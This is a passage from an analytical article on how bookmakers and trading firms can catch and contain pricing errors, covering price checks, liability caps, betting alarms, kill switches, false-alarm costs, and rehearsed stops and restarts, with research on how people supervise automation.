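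Price checks come first because they can stop an error before anyone bets on it. But engineers have to anticipate the type of fault, and firms tend to prepare for the one they have just had, as Knight did after its loss in October 2011. bet365 told the Northern Territory Wagering Commission that it had kept monitoring and validation controls in place after its 2025 error, but the Commission's decision doesn't explain what those controls check.

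Liability caps can limit the damage from a fault nobody anticipated. In the 2025 DraftKings case, one customer placed 27 bets with an average possible payout of about $34,600. If DraftKings had capped what one customer could win on a single player's results at $100,000, it would have refused the third bet, assuming each bet had the same possible payout. The cap would have worked without any check on whether the player was in the team.

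Alarms on unusual betting work best when they compare each market with its own normal activity. The average stake in the DraftKings case, $23.50, was ordinary, and 14 extra bets a minute would be hard to see in a large bookmaker's total. Alarms can also be set to detect many customers placing the same bet. In Sportsbet's 2019 case, 86% of the customers in the affected markets placed the same multi on nine matches.

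Automatic suspension closes the market as soon as an alarm is triggered. At Citigroup, software suspended 242 of the 284 orders while they were trading, and the FCA's figures suggest most had breached a limit on how quickly they could send messages. Staff escalated none of those suspensions in time. After its 2011 loss, Knight made one of its systems stop quoting prices after a single trade. A bookmaker could similarly close a rarely used market after one large bet until software has rechecked the price.

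If these controls fail, a person can use the kill switch, and after that the bookmaker can still review a bet before paying it. The Straight describes a customer who staked A$20 on a multi covering seven baseball matches in May 2025. Three parts of the bet lost, but a processing error led bet365 to credit him with A$53,585, which it later took back. Holding any payout above 1,000 times the stake for a quick check would have caught this error before bet365 credited him. The check would delay payment to a few genuine winners, so the bookmaker should set a short deadline for completing it.

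The next table pairs each failure with an early check that would probably have caught it and a later control that could have limited the damage.

| Failure | Early check | Later control |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Compare orders sent with customers' orders | Automatic stop at a position limit |
| FanDuel, 2018 | Compare the price change with the last play | Cap on total payouts |
| Sportsbet, May 2019 | Compare all prices before and after the update | Alarm on customers choosing the same multi |
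| BetEasy, 2019 | Test that a redundant leg leaves the odds unchanged | Cap on total payouts |
| Bellagio, 2020 | Second source for start times | Alarm on overnight betting at the kiosks |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Hard block on the basket's total value | Kill switch available to the monitoring desk |
| DraftKings, 2023 | Compare totals with players' averages | Cap on the game's combined liability |
| bet365, 2025 | Compare the odds with the product of the legs' odds | Review before payout |
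| DraftKings, 2025 | Compare the trader's entry with the team's line-up | Cap on one customer's winnings |

Extra checks help less if they all depend on the same data. Three checks that each miss 20% of errors together let through 0.8% if they fail independently. If all three stop working when a feed is down, and it is down 5% of the time, they let through nearly 6%. At Citigroup, missing market data spoiled both the field in which the trader checked the order's value and the warning about the basket's total. A bookmaker should therefore calculate its liability from its own record of bets, without using the engine's current odds.

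### What people miss when they supervise automation

Traders are a weak substitute for these controls because watching software is a different job from setting odds. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervision, describes how people who supervise a machine that very rarely fails become less able to predict what it will do. When it does fail, they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response.

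People can also be confident while missing an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly failed the automatic checks, or had a defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed the automatic checks, because they tested the code only in generic ways or misread the evidence, yet many remained highly confident.

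BetEasy's defect was silent because the engine returned the wrong odds in the same way as any other price. A check should catch such a defect and report it with a specific message, such as "Adding a redundant leg raised these odds from 8.40 to 757.58". A trader can act on that more easily than on a long list of prices.

People can also trust automated advice too much. In an experiment published in 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid advised participants to manoeuvre left or right. They followed its advice in 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. A more transparent version of the aid did not help them reject bad advice. They followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time with that version and 51.3% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

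Some of this research may exaggerate the problem for professional traders. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Evidence of the bias was much weaker among experts doing realistic work. But Citigroup's trader, a professional with real money at stake, dismissed 646 soft warnings at once.

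The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a more favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting it took extra work. Closing a market should therefore take one click, with the paperwork afterwards.

Studies disagree about what slows people down when they take back control from automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites earlier work in which a one-unit rise in trust slowed some participants' responses by 9.79 seconds, more than half the time that FanDuel offered its wrong price. The 2025 study did not find this effect. With more automation, its more engaged participants responded faster, and those with a higher workload were less accurate.

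Even an attentive trader cannot check 100,000 markets a day. At ten seconds each, checking them all once would take 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour shifts, and live prices would change long before then. If 0.01% of prices are wrong, as List suggested, a trader who checks 500 a shift will see an error about once in 20 shifts.

Reviewers also reject correct prices. If they judged an engine's odds as well as participants judged the aid's advice, then among 100,000 prices with ten errors, they would catch about four errors and reject nearly 25,000 correct prices. Traders should do much better, but they would need to be extraordinarily accurate to find the ten errors without rejecting far more correct prices than that.

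Traders are more useful when software gives them a few specific cases. They can ask a supplier what happened, read customers' messages, recognise a fault that no rule covers, and decide whether it is safe to reopen a market.

### How many false alarms are affordable

An alarm is useful only if traders have time to investigate it. The Straight's *NT-licensed bookies take 1.8 billion bets a year* reports that bookmakers licensed in the Northern Territory took A$42.4bn in bets in 2024–25. Those bets averaged A$23.56 each and came in at about 3,400 a minute.

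Suppose one bookmaker took all those bets, spread evenly across 100,000 markets that never closed. Each market would receive about one bet every half hour. An alarm sounds when a market receives a certain number of bets within one minute, and a trader spends ten minutes investigating each alarm. If customers bet independently, the false alarms would be as follows.

| Bets in a minute that trigger the alarm | False alarms a day | Traders' time a day |
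|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78,000 | 13,000 hours |
| 3 | 870 | 145 hours |
| 4 | 7 | 1.2 hours |

At 14 bets a minute, DraftKings' customers would have triggered the four-bet alarm after about 17 seconds. The three-bet alarm would have sounded only four seconds sooner and saved about $1,600 in expected losses, but it would produce more than 100 times as many false alarms.

At a 19% margin, closing one of these quiet markets for ten minutes costs the bookmaker about A$1.50 in expected profit. If a trader's time costs A$60 an hour, the investigation adds A$10. The four-bet alarm would cost about A$30,000 a year, and the three-bet alarm about A$3.6m.

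Real betting is much less even. A popular match can receive hundreds of bets a minute, many of them just after a goal, so each market needs a threshold based on its usual activity at that stage of a match. False alarms are also expensive. In the earlier World Cup example, closing every market on a match for ten minutes cost about €58,000 in expected profit. The engine should first check the price against a second data source and reopen the market automatically if the two agree. If that takes 30 seconds, the false alarm costs about €2,900.

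### What the kill switch should cover

A bookmaker needs to be able to stop one market without closing everything, but it also needs a wider stop for faults that staff can't locate. The table gives the estimated cost of stopping betting for an average bookmaker in Kambi's network. If 70 partners share €17bn in bets a year equally and earn an 11% margin, each makes about €51 a minute. The shares of betting and the major-event rate of 20 times the average are assumptions.

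| What the switch closes | When to use it | Assumed share of betting | Five minutes at an average time | Five minutes during a major event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market | One price looks wrong | 0.01% | Less than €1 | Less than €1 |
| All same-game multis on one sport | Several combinations look wrong | 2% | €5 | €102 |
| Everything priced from one feed | The supplier's data is late or wrong | 20% | €51 | €1,017 |
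| The whole book | Nobody can locate the fault | 100% | €254 | €5,085 |

These figures leave out customers who go to a rival and don't come back. Even so, closing everything for five minutes during a major event would cost much less than two minutes of the DraftKings error. The bookmaker can therefore let any trader on duty use any of these switches without asking a manager. It should record who made each closure and why, so that managers can spot traders who use the switch just to avoid an unwelcome bet.

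Traders also need a rule for choosing between the switches. They could close the smallest group of markets that clearly includes the fault, then close the next larger group if they still don't know how far the fault extends after one minute. Under that rule, BetEasy would have closed at least some markets at 11:11 and, if necessary, all its basketball multis by 11:12.

The switch should also stop cash-out, in which the engine buys back bets early, because a faulty engine could overpay for those bets just as it offers too much on new ones. Bets still waiting for acceptance should fail automatically, and customers should see at once that the bookmaker has not taken their money.

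The bookmaker should keep a record of the bets that the engine has already accepted, tell the customers immediately that it is checking the price, and hold any payout until it has decided what to do. If it has the right to cancel, it should cancel and refund all the affected bets, whichever outcome they back, before the event starts so that customers can bet again.

When a regulator has to approve the cancellation of bets, customers may wait weeks to get their stakes back. Massachusetts commissioner Eileen O'Brien suggested in 2023 that DraftKings could refund customers while the commission considered the case, although the chair knew of no regulation that would support this. Regulators could allow such refunds and still require the bookmaker to pay the winnings if they later rejected the cancellation.

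### Rehearsing a stop and a restart

A written list of controls doesn't show whether they work together. The SEC found that Knight's first assessment under the agency's market access rule mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Because of a drafting error, the certificate did not say that the controls complied.

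Citigroup tested its systems one at a time. The PRA criticised it for not testing how an order moved through several systems, which could have exposed gaps between their controls. A bookmaker's drill should follow a test bet from the customer's app to confirmation that the engine has refused it. Staff should record how long it took to notice the problem, use the switch and stop the last bet.

The bookmaker should hold some drills at night and some just after a change of shift, because Citigroup's usual monitoring team had handed over minutes before its error. It should also rehearse losing its main data feed, to check that the switch and the liability records still work without it.

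Restarting is less urgent than stopping, so it should require more evidence. The bookmaker needs to know what caused the fault, or at least to have disconnected the part of the system that contains it. Engineers need to show that the repaired engine has recovered all missing match data, that every price passes the checks, and that the alarm and switch both work. If they have restored an older version of the software, they also need to test it with current data, which Knight did not do.

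Replaying earlier bets is a good test, but the sample has to include unusual ones. Only 26 of the 3,440 multis placed by BetEasy's other customers contained an affected leg, so engineers replaying 100 of them at random would have had a 47% chance of missing the fault. Replaying a few bets for each type of leg and period would have found it with far fewer tests.

Someone who did not make the repair should review the results and approve the restart. Traders can then reopen a few markets with low stake and payout limits, compare the odds with an independent source, and raise the limits gradually. If the cause remains unclear, they can restart the unaffected markets and keep the doubtful ones closed.
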